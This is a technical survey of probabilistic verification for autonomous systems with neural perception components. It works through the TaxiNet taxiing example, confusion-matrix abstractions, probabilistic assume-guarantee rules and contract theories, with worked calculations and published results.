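# Probabilistic verification of autonomous systems with learned components, using scenario-based simulation

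## Learned components in control loops and what a probability of failure means

Probabilistic verification of autonomous systems is the study of how to bound the probability that a self-steering machine violates a stated safety requirement. Cars, aircraft and drones increasingly contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. This part is usually a neural network. Classical verification proves that a design meets its requirement in every situation the model covers, but such a proof is rarely available for a machine that steers by a network's interpretation of camera images. The field instead estimates or bounds the probability that the whole system fails under conditions that the analyst must specify.

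### TaxiNet and its loop

Much of this literature uses the same example, an experimental Boeing network called TaxiNet that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline of an airport taxiway. A camera on the right wing faces forward. From each picture the network estimates two quantities: the *cross-track error*, which is the sideways distance in metres from the centreline, and the *heading error*, which is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's direction and the line. A controller turns the two estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position. The network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, according to Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. (Other taxiing studies use other networks. The one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled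 Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters.)

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, write one round of this cycle as four steps, starting from the true state s(t) at time t:

- the camera yields an image r(t), a random draw from a distribution ρ that depends on s(t);
- the network computes an estimate y(t) = p(r(t));
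- the controller computes a command u(t) = g(y(t));
- the dynamics give the next state s(t+1) = f(s(t), u(t)).

Only the first step is random, because the same aircraft position can produce many different pictures. This makes the whole run random, even though the other three steps can be fully deterministic. The steps form a *closed loop*, in which a bad estimate moves the aircraft and so changes the next picture.

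To compute with the loop, both groups cut the aircraft's position into bands.

| Quantity | Bands (negative means left) |
|---|---|
| Cross-track error | far left, −8.0 to −4.8 m; left, −4.8 to −1.6 m; centre, −1.6 to 1.6 m; right, 1.6 to 4.8 m; far right, 4.8 to 8.0 m |
| Heading error | pointing left, −35° to −11.67°; straight, −11.67° to 11.66°; pointing right, 11.66° to 35° |

Combining the five bands of one variable with the three of the other gives 15 working states. An aircraft that exceeds 8 metres or 35 degrees enters one more state, *error*, and stays there. The 8-metre limit marks the edge of the taxiway, and beyond 35 degrees the aircraft becomes hard to manoeuvre. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) keeps the 15 states but uses a different network.

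*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that TaxiNet's outputs never leave the permitted range. This does not keep the aircraft safe, because the outputs are only estimates of its position. The aircraft can be in the grass while the network estimates that it is on the centerline.

The probability of failure depends on how failure is defined. An earlier study, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), used a stricter Boeing requirement, that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and tested it in simulated runs of 30 seconds. The 15-state model cannot represent that limit because it falls inside the centre band of the table. A failure probability computed for the 8-metre limit does not give the probability of exceeding the 1.5-metre one.

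### Why nobody proves it for every image

*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual reasons these systems are hard to verify: the networks are large, there is no formal specification, and the networks are sensitive to small changes in the surroundings. Some of these reasons hold up better today than others.

The first difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A TaxiNet picture has 216,000 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows 256^216,000 pictures, a number with about 520,000 digits. Because there are too many to check one by one, modern verifiers compute bounds on a network's output over a whole set of inputs at once. In the 2026 round of the field's annual competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that give collision-avoidance advice from five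 numerical inputs. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters. Yet Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The contest's image questions mostly ask whether slightly altering the pixels of a given picture can change the network's answer. Proving that it cannot does not show that the network is right for every picture a camera might take.

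The missing specification seems to be the deeper problem, because more computing power would not supply it. For TaxiNet, one would like to prove that every picture taken from 3 metres left of the line produces an estimate close to 3 metres left, but nobody can write down the set of all such pictures. *CAMUS* (2019) observes that any grid of pixel values is technically an image, but few such grids make sense, and there is no way to describe which ones do. *Certified Control* (2021) adds that engineers use machine learning for perception precisely because they have no concise statement of the right answer.

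Light and weather make the problem worse because they change the image while the aircraft's position stays the same. TaxiNet puts the heading in the correct band for about 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. A proof that covers small pixel changes to a photograph taken at noon does not cover images taken at dusk.

One way to define the set of possible images is to replace the camera with a second network that generates an image from the aircraft's position and a few extra numbers describing the surroundings. The set is then every image the generator can produce. The 2026 competition included a taxiing controller of this type, with four inputs instead of pixels, and nine tools resolved all 60 queries about it. Verifying the loop over many steps takes far more computation. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and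 Barrett (2026) used 1,043 GPU hours on an emergency-braking problem with 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images. They settled all 10,000 starting regions, proving 6,536 safe and finding failures in the other 3,464. They state that their guarantee holds for the system with the generator in it, and no formal result ties the generator to a real camera.

### Terms, with TaxiNet for each

A *trace* lists the state at each time step of one run. A short TaxiNet trace might be (centre, straight), (right, pointing right), (right, straight). A *safety requirement* is a condition that every acceptable trace meets. For TaxiNet, the requirement is that the error state never appears in the trace.

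A *Markov chain* is a model in which the next state is drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on the present state. TaxiNet's loop is a Markov chain if, in each of the 15 states, the network's outputs follow a fixed distribution and each new picture is drawn independently. A *Markov decision process* adds choices with no assigned probabilities. If nobody knows how often the taxiway will be dark, whether it is bright or dark can be modeled as such a choice, and the analysis searches for the choices that make failure most likely.

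A *contract* pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component's behavior when the assumption holds. A contract for TaxiNet might assume daylight and a clean lens, and guarantee that the network never reports "far left" for an aircraft on the far right. A *scenario* is a kind of situation with a probability distribution over its details, such as taxiing at night from a random starting offset. Watson and colleagues use the word more narrowly to mean a lighting condition plus a number of time steps, such as bright light for 20 steps.

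### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The *failure probability per run* is the fraction of traces that would reach the error state if the run were repeated indefinitely. It is defined only once we specify how the run starts, how long it lasts and the conditions it takes place under.

*Confidence* is a property of the statistical procedure, not of the aircraft. Suppose engineers simulate 300 independent taxi runs and see no failure. If the true failure probability is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)^300, which drops below 5% once q exceeds about 1%. So the rule "after 300 clean runs, declare the failure probability to be at most 1%" gives a false limit in at most 5% of repeated uses. This is what "95% confidence" means; it does not mean that the aircraft is safe 95% of the time. For the same aircraft and the same 300 clean runs, 99% confidence requires a looser limit of about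 1.5%.

*Accuracy* is the share of individual images that the network classifies correctly. On Boeing's test images, TaxiNet identifies the right cross-track band 62% of the time and the right heading band 70% of the time. Whether accuracy this low is dangerous depends on which mistakes the network makes and where the aircraft is when it makes them.

### Same accuracy, different failure probability

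This example calculation uses the controller and dynamics from the TaxiNet model of Păsăreanu and colleagues, with two invented networks. The aircraft starts in the centre, heading straight. Each network gives the right pair of bands on 90% of pictures in every state, and its errors on successive pictures are independent.

When the first network misclassifies an aircraft that is centred and straight, it outputs "left of the line, pointing right". The controller then keeps the aircraft going straight, as it would with the correct output. The aircraft therefore never leaves the line, and the failure probability is zero even if the network makes this mistake on every picture and its accuracy is 0%.

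When the second network errs, it outputs "centre, pointing left", and the controller responds with a right turn.

| True state | After a correct report (90%) | After a wrong report (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| centre, straight | stays there | right, pointing right |
| right, pointing right | right, straight | **error** (past 35°) |
| right, straight | centre, pointing left | same as after a correct report |
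| centre, pointing left | centre, straight | same as after a correct report |

(In the last two rows the network still errs on one picture in ten, but with reports that lead to the correct command anyway.)

Failure takes two wrong reports in a row, starting from the centred state, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. An aircraft that recovers after the first mistake is back where it began four steps after it left. Write a(n) for the probability of being centred and straight at step n. Then

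a(n+1) = 0.9 a(n) + 0.09 a(n−3),

with a(0) = 1 and no second term for the first three steps. The probability of failure within N steps is 0.01 × [a(0) + a(1) + … + a(N−2)]. For two steps that gives 1%. For twenty it gives 14%. The two networks have the same accuracy in every state, and one of them fails in about one run out of seven while the other never fails.

The earlier figures also depend on the assumption that successive errors are independent. Low sun, however, persists from one picture to the next. Suppose the second network gets every picture wrong in one run out of ten and none wrong in the other nine. Its accuracy on a test set that mixes the two kinds of run is still 90%, but its failure probability is now 10% for any run of two steps or more. That is ten times the earlier figure for a two-step run and somewhat less than the earlier figure for a twenty-step run. A Markov chain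 over the 15 states cannot represent such clustered errors unless its builder adds the sun to the state.

Real errors also cluster by position, which an average over all positions hides. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) mapped TaxiNet's errors and found them unusually large in two corners of the map, especially for an aircraft that starts on the right with a negative heading. These errors occurred because the camera is mounted on the right wing and has a lopsided view of the runway.

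### Two ways to divide the problem

Engineers can divide the system into components, treating the learned part (camera and network together) as one component and the conventional parts as others. They study each with whatever method suits it and then combine the results. This reduces computation because three components with 100 states each can have a million joint states, and an analysis of the parts need never build them all. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed contracts for this purpose in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*. In the 2023 TaxiNet study, a table of frequencies represented the camera and network. The table's size depends on the number of output bands, not the number of network parameters. A 30-step analysis of the resulting model took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

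The other way to divide the problem is by stage of the task. A long taxi run might consist of a bright stretch, a dark one and another bright one. Watson and colleagues analyse each kind of stretch once, store the result and reuse it wherever that kind of stretch occurs. Preparing all the TaxiNet results took about 80 seconds, and joining them in any order then took almost no time. A standard tool took 482 seconds for one fixed sequence of 64 bright stretches. The gain is larger when nobody knows the order in advance. Ten stretches, each bright or dark, can form 1,024 sequences, and two stored results cover all of them.

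The frequency table treats an aircraft 1.5 metres left of the line and one 1.5 metres right of it as the same case, although the camera images differ. Watson and colleagues advise treating their computed probabilities with caution because the models are so coarse. The cut between stages creates another problem. The aircraft starts a dark stretch in whatever state it finished the bright one, so one failure probability per stretch is not enough. The analyst needs one for each of the 15 starting states, along with the probability of each end state if the aircraft survives.

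## Assume-guarantee rules for probabilistic systems

Analysing components separately saves work only if some rule joins the results into a result for the whole system. The classical rule contains no probabilities. Take two components, M1 and M2, that run side by side, and write M1‖M2 for the pair. Write ⟨A⟩ M2 ⟨G⟩ for the claim that G holds in every system that contains M2 and satisfies A. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

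- M1 satisfies A in any surroundings;
- ⟨A⟩ M2 ⟨G⟩ holds;
- therefore M1‖M2 satisfies G.

For TaxiNet, M1 could be the camera and network, M2 the controller and aircraft, and A the statement that the network never reports "far left" for an aircraft on the far right. Checking the second premise then requires A and a model of the controller and aircraft, but not the network. The method saves work when A is much smaller than the component it describes.

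A real network satisfies a "never" condition like this on most runs but violates it on some, so the rule has to propagate a probability from the first premise to the conclusion.

### Probabilistic automata and adversaries

*Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) presented the first fully automatic assume-guarantee method for systems with both probabilistic and nondeterministic behaviour. Each component is a *probabilistic automaton*, which has a set of states, one of them initial, and a list of transitions. Each transition leaves one state, carries an action label such as *warn* or *shutdown*, and leads to a probability distribution over next states. Where several transitions leave the same state, the choice between them is nondeterministic, meaning that the model assigns it no probabilities. A Markov decision process is the special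 case in which the transitions leaving each state all have different labels. When two automata run in parallel, they take shared actions together and all other actions separately.

An *adversary* is a rule that settles the open choices by picking each next transition, possibly at random, based on the history of the run. Fixing the adversary leaves only random choices, so every event has a probability. For a component analysed alone, the adversary stands for everything outside it, including the other components and the order in which they act.

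A *probabilistic safety property*, written ⟨A⟩≥p, holds if A has probability at least p under every adversary. A is a condition on the sequence of action labels, called a "trace" in this literature. A small finite automaton represents A by reading the actions one at a time and entering an error state at the first violation that later actions cannot repair. For "*warn* occurs before *shutdown*", three states are enough: a start state, a safe state if *warn* comes first, and an error state if *shutdown* does. Deadlines also fit this format, because "the run ends within two time steps" is irreparably violated at the third step.

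### From a triple to a linear program

The probabilistic version of the claim about M2 is the *triple* ⟨A⟩≥pA M ⟨G⟩≥pG. It holds if G has probability at least pG under every adversary of M for which A has probability at least pA. Both probabilities are taken over all runs, including those in which A fails, so pG is not a bound on the conditional probability of G given A.

A computer cannot try every adversary, since there are infinitely many. The check works by looking for a single one that breaks the triple:

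1. The triple is false exactly when some adversary gives A at least pA and G less than pG.
2. Run M next to the error automata for A and G. Each state of this combined model records the state of M and whether a violation of A or of G has occurred.
3. In the combined model, the adversary must reach an error state for A with probability at most 1 − pA and an error state for G with probability above 1 − pG.
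4. One adversary has to do both. Separate checks would not settle the matter, because one adversary might respect A and a different one violate G.
5. For each transition, introduce an unknown for the expected number of times the adversary uses it. What flows into a state must flow out again unless the run stops there, which gives linear constraints. The two error probabilities are also linear in these unknowns.

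The remaining problem is a *linear program*, which existing solvers can solve efficiently, in time polynomial in the size of the combined model. If the solver finds a solution, the values of the unknowns define the offending adversary. If no solution exists, the triple holds. This technique, *multi-objective model checking*, existed before Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied it to components.

The rule for the whole system then has the same form as before. If M1 satisfies ⟨A⟩≥pA, and ⟨A⟩≥pA M2 ⟨G⟩≥pG holds, then M1‖M2 satisfies ⟨G⟩≥pG.

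The proof starts with an arbitrary adversary of the whole system. For M2, that adversary and M1 together act as a single adversary, called a projection. A property that mentions only a component's own actions has the same probability in the whole system as in that component under its projected adversary. By the first premise, A has probability at least pA under any projected adversary of M1, so the same bound holds in the whole system and in M2 under its projected adversary. The triple covers all adversaries of M2, including this one, so G has probability at least pG.

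### A controller that sometimes forgets to warn

Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the rule with a controller that shuts down a device. When the controller detects a problem, it sends *warn* and then *shutdown*, but with probability 0.2 it omits the warning. The device always powers down correctly if warned, but fails with probability 0.1 if not. G is the property that *fail* never occurs. When the controller and device are analysed as one system, the probability of failure is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so G holds with probability 0.98.

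To get the same figure by analysing the components separately, let A be the property "*warn* occurs before *shutdown*". The controller satisfies A with probability 0.8, which establishes the first premise.

For the second, set the controller aside and let an adversary operate the device. In the initial state it sends *warn* with probability w or *shutdown* with probability s, and it may also do nothing, so w + s ≤ 1. It violates A with probability s and G with probability 0.1s. The linear program is therefore

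maximise 0.1s, subject to s ≤ 0.2, w + s ≤ 1 and w, s ≥ 0.

The maximum is 0.02, at s = 0.2. No adversary that respects the assumption can make the device fail more often than that, so the triple holds with pG = 0.98, and the rule gives 0.98 for the pair.

The worst adversary here must choose at random, with unequal probabilities, whether to send a warning before *shutdown*. A deterministic adversary can only warn every time, which causes no failures, or never warn, which violates the assumption. A check limited to deterministic adversaries would therefore give the false result that the device never fails.

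In an extended version from 2013, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, in *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking*, leave pA open and compute the whole trade-off. For this device the best guarantee is pG = 0.9 + 0.1pA. A designer who needs only 0.97 can therefore accept pA = 0.7, which means a cheaper controller that forgets up to 30% of its warnings. (The published example has this last inequality the wrong way round.)

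### Circular rules and independent parts

The basic rule requires M1 to satisfy A in any surroundings, and that is often too much to ask. Suppose the controller drops its warning whenever the device floods it with status messages. No useful bound on the warning exists until someone rules out the flood. The *circular rule* allows for this with three premises:

- the device, in any surroundings, avoids flooding with probability at least p2;
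- given that, the controller warns before shutdown with probability at least p1;
- given that, the device avoids failure with probability at least pG.

The pair then avoids failure with probability at least pG. The reasoning goes from the device to the controller and back, but it starts from a claim about the device that requires no assumptions. For systems with more components, applying the basic rule repeatedly gives a chain in which each component's guarantee is the assumption for the next.

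A separate rule applies to components that are independent because they share no actions, directly or through their assumptions. If two such components each work with probability at least 0.9, then at least one works with probability at least 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.99. Without independence, the guaranteed lower bound is 0.9. Two cameras on the same aircraft would not qualify, because low sun can blind both at once.

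The 2013 paper also covers averages, such as expected running time, and properties of the form "this eventually happens". For the second kind, Kwiatkowska and colleagues consider only adversaries under which every component keeps moving. Without this condition, an adversary could run one component forever and never run the other, which cannot violate a safety property but could prevent the event from happening.

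One of their examples is a machine that must finish two jobs. In slow mode, a job takes three seconds and always succeeds. In fast mode, each attempt takes one second and fails 10% of the time. The assumption is that the controller never switches the machine off and that it orders slow mode at most 0.5 times on average. Doing both jobs in fast mode takes 20/9 seconds on average, including retries, and doing a job in slow mode instead adds an average of 17/9 seconds. The expected total is therefore at most 20/9 + 0.5 × 17/9 = 19/6, or about 3.2 seconds.

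### Bounds and running times

An engineer usually wants the probability itself more than a yes-or-no answer about a preset threshold. Two computations give a lower bound on the probability of G. The first finds the minimum probability of A in M1 over all adversaries. The second finds the minimum probability of G in M2 over the adversaries that satisfy A with at least that probability. To get an upper bound on the minimum probability of G, the engineer fixes M2's behaviour according to the worst adversary from the second computation and analyses M1 together with this reduced M2. The reduced M2 has only some of M2's possible behaviours, so the true minimum cannot be higher than the result.

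The two large case studies come from computer networking. One is a randomised algorithm by Aspnes and Herlihy that lets processes agree on a value with the help of shared coin tosses. K is a parameter of the coin. The other is Zeroconf, a protocol by which a device joining a network picks its own address after sending a number of probes. These are some of the 2013 results:

| Model | States in the whole system | Time, whole system | Time, by parts | Exact error probability | Bound by parts |
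|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of 3 processes in 3 rounds, K = 2 | 1,418,545 | 3,589 s | 23.5 s | 0.229092 | 0.229092 |
| The same in 4 rounds, K = 2 | 150,487,585 | 20,372 s | 200.1 s | 0.052483 | 0.052483 |
| The same in 4 rounds, K = 20 | 2,028,200,209 | out of memory | 243.4 s | unknown | 0.000623 |
| Zeroconf, fresh address, 8 probes | 1,892,952 | 141.5 s | 31.8 s | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
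| Zeroconf, done by time 14, 4 probes | 2,288,771 | 49.6 s | 74.3 s | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

For the agreement algorithm, the gain is large and the bounds lose no precision. Coin tosses in different rounds are independent, so the rule for independent components applies. The results are weaker for Zeroconf, where the bound on the chance of a wrong address with eight probes is valid but more than 9,000 times the true value. A bound can be this loose because the rule keeps only one or two properties of each component. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call their bounds "generally quite precise", which describes the first case study better than the second. In the last row, the analysis by parts is also slower, because solving the linear program takes longer than the optimised routines that PRISM, the model checker used for all these figures, runs on a whole system.

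### Learning the assumption

In these case studies the researchers wrote each assumption A by hand, using what they knew about the models. Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker automated this step in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* with Angluin's L* algorithm. L* reconstructs an unknown finite automaton by querying whether it accepts a given sequence of actions and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Here a probabilistic model checker answers both kinds of query.

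Only the automaton A has to be learned, because the probability pA can be calculated once A is fixed. One calculation finds the smallest pA for which M2 guarantees G, and another checks whether M1 satisfies A with at least that probability.

For the controller and device, the target for G is 0.98, so the device may fail with probability at most 0.02. *Shutdown* alone makes it fail with probability 0.1, so the assumption must exclude that sequence. The first proposed assumption is "*shutdown* never occurs", which would be enough for the device if it held with probability 0.8. But the controller always sends *shutdown* eventually, so the assumption holds with probability 0. The model checker returns the controller's most likely violation, *warn* followed by *shutdown*, and checks that this sequence does not make the device fail. L* therefore admits the sequence, and after a few more queries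 it proposes "*warn* occurs before *shutdown*", which passes both checks at 0.8.

With a target of 0.99, the first proposal is the same, but this time the counterexample is real. The run without a warning has probability 0.2, and the probability that this run occurs and ends in failure is 0.02, twice the 0.01 that the target permits. The procedure stops and reports that the system misses its target.

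The procedure may fail to prove G even when the system satisfies it, because there may be no assumption of this form that is sufficient. In the non-probabilistic setting, a weakest sufficient assumption always exists, and L* can use it as the learning target. The probabilistic setting is harder partly because two sequences can each be harmless alone but violate the bound when one assumption admits both. If the procedure can make no further progress, it returns the best lower and upper bounds found so far.

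In the experiments, the learned assumptions were small. One with 14 states replaced a 38,193-state part of the agreement algorithm, and the whole analysis took 864 seconds, whereas PRISM had not finished analysing the undivided system after 24 hours. The slides for *Compositional probabilistic verification*, a 2011 lecture at the SFM-11:CONNECT Summer School, list a four-state assumption for a 427,363-state component in a model of NASA's Mars rovers. The lower bounds agreed with the exact values wherever PRISM could compute them. The upper bounds were exact for a sensor network but equal to 1, and therefore uninformative, for the agreement algorithm. Feng and colleagues selected case studies that suited the rule, so the results show what it can do in favourable cases but not how common those cases are.

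In *Learning-based Compositional Verification for Synchronous Probabilistic Systems*, Feng, Han and colleagues use richer assumptions, which can contain probabilities, for components that move in lockstep. However, their procedure for checking whether a component fits such an assumption may never terminate. Feng concludes in a later doctoral thesis that learned assumptions are small, but that the methods can involve high complexity or even undecidable problems, which no algorithm can solve in every case.

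### Contracts beyond finite automata

Finite automata suit network protocols better than vehicles, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Another line of work still pairs assumptions with guarantees but describes behaviour more generally. An early theory by Delahaye and Caillaud, in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), covers the reliability of components. They described it as very general, with few direct applications.

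In *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements*, Li, Nuzzo and colleagues (2017) address control loops by writing probabilistic constraints directly into the assumption and the guarantee. An assumption might be that a gust exceeds some strength with probability at most 1%, and a guarantee that the vehicle stays in its lane with probability at least 99%. Such constraints have no closed formula except for a few kinds of random model, so they replace them with stricter ones that an optimiser can handle. A design that meets the stricter constraints also meets the original requirement, but some acceptable designs will fail the stricter constraints.

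The most general theory here is Hampus and Nyberg's *A Theory of Probabilistic Contracts*. It allows continuous time, continuous states and any probability distribution over whole traces, and it cites machine learning as one reason for needing probabilities. It includes inference rules for showing that contracts for the parts together imply the contract for the whole, which Hampus and Nyberg demonstrate on an automatic emergency brake. Their *Verifying Refinement of Probabilistic Contracts Using Timed Automata (With Proofs)* automates a version of that check. A typical requirement there is that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 10,000 hours stays below 0.05. Blohm, Fränzle and colleagues (2025) also take up this approach in *Towards Probabilistic Contracts for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*.

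These theories establish that a design is sound if each component satisfies its contract. Checking that a component does so is a separate problem, and it is hard when the component is a neural network.

### What a learned component breaks

The rules of Kwiatkowska and colleagues require a component to be modeled as a finite automaton, but nobody has such a model for a perception network. Its transitions would have to map an aircraft's position to a distribution over the network's reports, and that distribution depends on the images the network receives. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025) list such black-box components among the reasons full verification has long been intractable.

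Testing establishes less than the triple requires. Suppose the device in the shutdown example is a black box. Engineers connect it to a controller that omits one warning in five at random, run the pair many times and see failures in 2% of runs. They record the contract "if warnings come with probability at least 0.8, the device avoids failure with probability at least 0.98".

Suppose that a device that gets no warning fails if and only if it is hot, and that it is hot in 10% of runs. Random omissions coincide with heat in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of runs, as the engineers observed. A different controller might omit the warning exactly when the device is hot. It omits only 10% of its warnings and so satisfies the assumption, but the system fails in 10% of runs.

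With an automaton that included heat, the linear program would have found this second controller and returned a guarantee of 0.9. The tests gave 0.98 because they sampled a single adversary, and more runs with the same controller would only have made that figure more precise.

Low sun can affect a camera the way heat affects the component in the earlier example. Suppose engineers measure a taxiing network's errors on a mix of flights from all hours. The result may not hold for an airline that lands only at dusk, even if its flights satisfy every assumption in the contract. Because the system runs in a closed loop, a new controller also changes the images the camera takes, so the engineers' test conditions no longer apply, even if the airport and the weather stay the same.

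Engineers can get around this by building a small automaton from the network's measured error frequencies or by writing the tested conditions into the contract as an assumption. They can also start from the controller and the aircraft and calculate which perception errors the two can tolerate.

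## Modelling a perception network by its error frequencies

The small automaton that replaces a perception network can be a table of how often the network makes each mistake. Păsăreanu and colleagues built such a table for TaxiNet from a set of images with known true positions, without a model of the camera or access to the network's internals.

### From labelled images to a Markov chain

Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images. For each one, the researchers compared the true band with the band that the network reported, and they counted the combinations. Machine-learning engineers call such a grid of counts a *confusion matrix*, and they usually compute one anyway when they evaluate a classifier. These are the counts for heading, with each count's share of its row in brackets:

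| True heading | Reported straight | Reported pointing left | Reported pointing right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) | 7,035 |
| pointing left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 | 2,101 |
| pointing right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) | 1,972 |

Write C(s, y) for the number of images with true state s on which the network reported y. The *perception abstraction* α divides each count by its row total:

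α(s, y) = C(s, y) / Σ C(s, y′), where the sum runs over all possible reports y′.

An aircraft that really is straight therefore produces the report "pointing left" with probability 2,139/7,035 = 0.304.

Even without a controller, the table shows that TaxiNet recognises 96% of left-pointing aircraft but only 52% of right-pointing ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the camera's position is the reason. The network was wrong about more than half of the 4,360 images it labelled "pointing left". In a second table, which covers position, errors are common, but the entries for confusing the left and right sides of the line are all zero. The accuracies given earlier, 62.39% for position and 69.99% for heading, come from these two tables.

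The controller g and the dynamics f complete the loop. As Watson and colleagues write it, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ in one step is the total probability of all the reports that lead there:

P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), where the sum runs over the reports y with f(s, g(y)) = s′.

An aircraft that is centred and straight will be on the right and pointing right one step later if the controller orders a right turn. When the network reports the position correctly, the controller does this only if the network also reports "pointing left", so the transition has probability 0.304. Position errors add to this. Suppose the network placed a centred aircraft left of the line in 10% of pictures (an invented figure) and otherwise reported its position correctly. In those 10%, the controller would turn right unless the network reported "pointing right", which happens 2.1% of the time.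 The transition probability would then be 0.9 × 0.304 + 0.1 × 0.979 = 0.37.

Doing this for every pair of states yields a Markov chain, and PRISM computes the probability that the chain reaches an error state within a chosen number of steps. The calculation does not use the network's weights or the pixels, so the size of the network does not matter. After retraining, the engineers only have to count the network's errors again.

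Later researchers have also used this idea. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) uses tables of this kind to restrict what a controller may do, and *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* has a version in which the network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single one.

### The closed-loop results for TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed the system twice, once as it stood and once with a *run-time guard*, a check that rejects pictures the network will probably misjudge. The check consists of rules about the values of individual neurons, which a decision-tree algorithm extracted from the network. One published rule has eight conditions on seven neurons. A picture that meets all eight will probably produce an estimate that is off by more than 1 metre or more than 5 degrees. (That is a demanding standard for TaxiNet, whose average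 errors on the test images are 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees.)

If an image fails the check, the camera takes another. After a set number of failures in a row, the system aborts and hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed, and the researchers rebuilt both tables from these alone.

They plot the resulting failure probabilities without printing the values, but they also published the model code. Solving that code for an aircraft that starts centred and straight gives these figures:

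| Length of run | Leaves the taxiway, no check | Leaves the taxiway, with check | Turns past 35°, no check | Turns past 35°, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 10 steps | 7.1% | 4.1% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

The check cuts most of these probabilities by about half, but they are still far too high for an aircraft. Even with the check, about one ten-step run in 25 ends with the aircraft off the taxiway. The runs are short because a separate planning layer sets waypoints and this system steers only from one to the next, so a full taxi route would contain many such runs. Boeing's system was at an early stage, and the company cared more about the trends than the exact probabilities, but it began retraining the network in response to the tables.

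Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude that "improved accuracy of the DNN [deep neural network] translates into improved safety". This is true of this network and this check, but not in general, as the earlier example of two equally accurate networks showed.

### A car at a crossing

Two years earlier, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray had used a confusion matrix in much the same way for a car, in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021). The road is a row of 65 cells with a stretch of sidewalk beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is on that stretch, the car must stop at cell 56, and otherwise it must not stop. At every step the network labels the stretch "pedestrian", "other object" or "empty", and the controller acts as if the label were correct. The car slows to a very low speed if the label is "other object" and speeds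 up if it is "empty". Its speed changes by at most one cell per step.

In their main example the network labels a real pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as another object with probability 2/15, and as nothing with probability 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 and brakes at every step travels 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which takes it from cell 1 to exactly cell 56. It cannot afford a single step without braking. The first nine labels must therefore be "pedestrian" or "other object", since both slow the car, and the tenth must be "pedestrian". The probability of that is

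(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.089.

(The paper prints 0.895, which has a misplaced decimal point.) So a car whose network recognises pedestrians two times out of three stops for them only about one time in eleven. Slower cars generally do better because they have time to recover from a wrong label.

Badithela and colleagues also varied two standard measures of a detector. *Recall* is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and *precision* is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other. Developers of safety-critical systems tend to favour recall. In this example, higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop for a trash can or for nothing at all, which violates the other half of the requirement. Like accuracy, neither measure is a reliable measure of safety on its own.

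An ordinary confusion matrix also counts errors that make no difference to the car. If five people are waiting at a crossing and the detector finds three, the matrix records two misses, but the car still stops. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, therefore count whether the detector found *any* of the pedestrians present. They also keep a separate table for each range of distances, since detection performance varies with distance. When they tested this with YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, on the nuScenes collection of street scenes, the computed probabilities of meeting the requirement were higher than those from the ordinary matrix. A higher probability is not necessarily more accurate, but there is good reason for the change here, because the new tables leave out mistakes that could not have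 affected the car.

The crossing itself stays simple throughout. Whoever or whatever is there never moves, and the car knows exactly where the crossing is.

### What a single row averages over

The table assigns the same error rates to every position within a band. Suppose that TaxiNet never misreads pictures taken within a metre of the line but misreads 40% of those taken further out in the centre band, and that the test set contains equal numbers of both. The table then shows a 20% error rate, but an aircraft that settles 1.4 metres to the right of the line would face a 40% error rate at every step while it stayed there. The 20% is correct as an average over the test images, but the closed loop determines how much time the aircraft spends at each position, and this may differ from how the test images are distributed.

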